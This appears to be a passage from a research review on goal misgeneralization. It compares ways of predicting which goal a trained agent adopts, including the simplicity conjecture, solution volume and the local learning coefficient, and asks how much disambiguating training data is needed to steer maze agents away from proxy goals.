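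Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 maze agents identically, but the agents' preferences varied widely. Any forecast based only on the training procedure must be the same for all of them, so it can't predict these differences. Measuring each agent's starting weights could in principle capture some of this variation.

### Is the simplest goal the default?

According to a 2022 conjecture, among the goals that succeed in training, an agent will by default adopt the one that requires fixing the fewest parameters. This would allow a forecast without pilot runs. In a network with three weights, the solutions for a goal that fixes one weight form a surface, and the solutions for a goal that fixes two form a line. Gradient descent is more likely to reach the surface. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" would presumably fix fewer weights than "pick up the coin and go to the end".

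The difference in volume can be large. If each weight lies between −1 and 1, and a solution works when it is within 0.01 of the surface or line, then the solutions that work fill about 1% of the space for the surface and about 0.008% for the line. The ratio between these volumes grows exponentially with the number of weights that must be fixed.

The conjecture's proponents offered it as an intuition and ran no experiments, but Scimeca and colleagues provide some evidence from classifiers. They cite a theoretical result that the chance of random weights producing a given function falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program for that function. In their own tests, the region around colour-based networks was wider and flatter than around orientation-based ones. They also connected the two kinds of network by a path along which training error stayed near zero, and networks along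 it relied mainly on colour until close to the orientation end.

Solution volume only partly matched the networks' preferences. In the experiment with perturbed weights, networks retained colour best, followed by shape, size and orientation. But the networks preferred size to shape, and size needed fewer parameters. Solution volume therefore correctly placed colour first and orientation last, but it put shape and size in the wrong order.

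The experiment that repeated the dish in several input grids is harder to explain with the conjecture. A simple agent could score each square by adding up weighted inputs. To pursue only the dish, its weights on the D dish grids must add up to 1 and its cheese weight must be 0, while pursuing only the cheese requires dish weights that add up to 0 and a cheese weight of 1. Each goal fixes two quantities whatever D is, so counting fixed parameters predicts that D has no effect. But in the experiment, raising D made agents much more likely to follow the dish.

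One possible explanation is that the dish solution lies closer to the small random weights where training begins, because with 24 dish grids each weight only has to reach 1/24. This explanation depends on where training starts and which weights change fastest, so it no longer follows from the number of parameters that a goal fixes.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) made this idea more exact in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They measure a policy's complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which describes how quickly the volume of near-equivalent weights shrinks as the allowed error shrinks. If error grows with the square of the distance from a solution, λ is 1/2 for the surface in the example above and 1 for the line. Unlike a count, λ also works when a network's weights don't divide neatly into fixed and free ones.

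They prove that an idealized learner, which weighs policies by regret and complexity, can prefer a simple policy with high regret while it has little data and switch to a better, more complex one later. The switch happens at about n* episodes, where:

> n* / ln n* = (extra complexity of the better policy) / (regret it saves)

They then trained agents on a simplified Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was fixed in the corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, then to head for the corner region in a fixed way, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Each change came with a sharp drop in regret and a sharp rise in λ.

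The 2022 discussion mentions an agent in a game by Shah and colleagues that began by chopping every tree it could and later learned to leave enough standing for more to grow. This is good evidence that simple policies come first, but the agent didn't stay with one. The conjecture concerns goals that do equally well in training, and with disambiguating data they no longer do.

The experiments also show why a complexity score is hard to obtain before training. λ is a property of a particular set of weights, and it fell gradually during the final phase of every run while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The same goal can therefore have different scores depending on how the network implements it. To compare a proxy with the intended goal, a designer would need a separate network that pursues each, which means training on data that distinguish the two.

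### From preferences to thresholds

Of these measures, only the description lengths come with a direct comparison to threshold fractions.

| Measure | What it requires | Preference on ambiguous data | Threshold fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability before training | a linear classifier | right for two pairs of image features | no forecast |
| Ratio of description lengths | a short fine-tuning run per feature | higher ratios went with using the target feature | ranked 20 pairs, with correlations of −0.50 to −0.82 |
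| Epochs to learn a cue | a training run per cue | right for low-level cues against symbols | no forecast |
| Prediction depth | a training run per feature | right in six out of six cases | no forecast |
| Saliency matrix | many agents in the same game | predicted agents with two training stages much better than guessing | no forecast |

A ranking helps a designer decide which of several proxies needs the most counterexamples, but not whether that proxy needs 1% or 10%. Two of the tasks that Cruz and colleagues tested had similar ratios but thresholds that differed by a factor of five.

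The formula from Elliott and colleagues suggests what a numerical forecast would look like. Suppose a proxy policy loses an average reward of L on each disambiguating level and nothing elsewhere. Its regret is then α × L, and the switch to the intended goal needs roughly:

> α = (extra complexity of the intended goal) × ln n / (L × n)

If the extra complexity is 50, L is 0.5 and training lasts a million episodes, α is about 0.14%. With ten million episodes, α falls to about 0.016%. Doubling the extra complexity doubles α. These figures are extrapolated from the theory and leave out exploration. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between their idealized learner and gradient descent is an open problem.

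The latent policy gradient model could be similarly extended by simulating training in which a share α of the mazes contains a distractor that separates colour from shape. But its 100 simulated steps represent an entire training stage of 3 million real steps, and Brown and Young fitted them to final preferences. A threshold depends on how fast preferences change, so someone would first have to match the simulated steps to real training time.

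For either approach, a convincing test would predict the fraction of disambiguating data needed for a new proxy before anyone trained a model on it. A researcher could run a weaker test without new training, because Lovering's 20 feature pairs have both a description-length ratio and a measured threshold. They could fit a curve to some pairs and predict the thresholds of the others. The result would be coarse because the study tested widely spaced rates of disambiguating examples.
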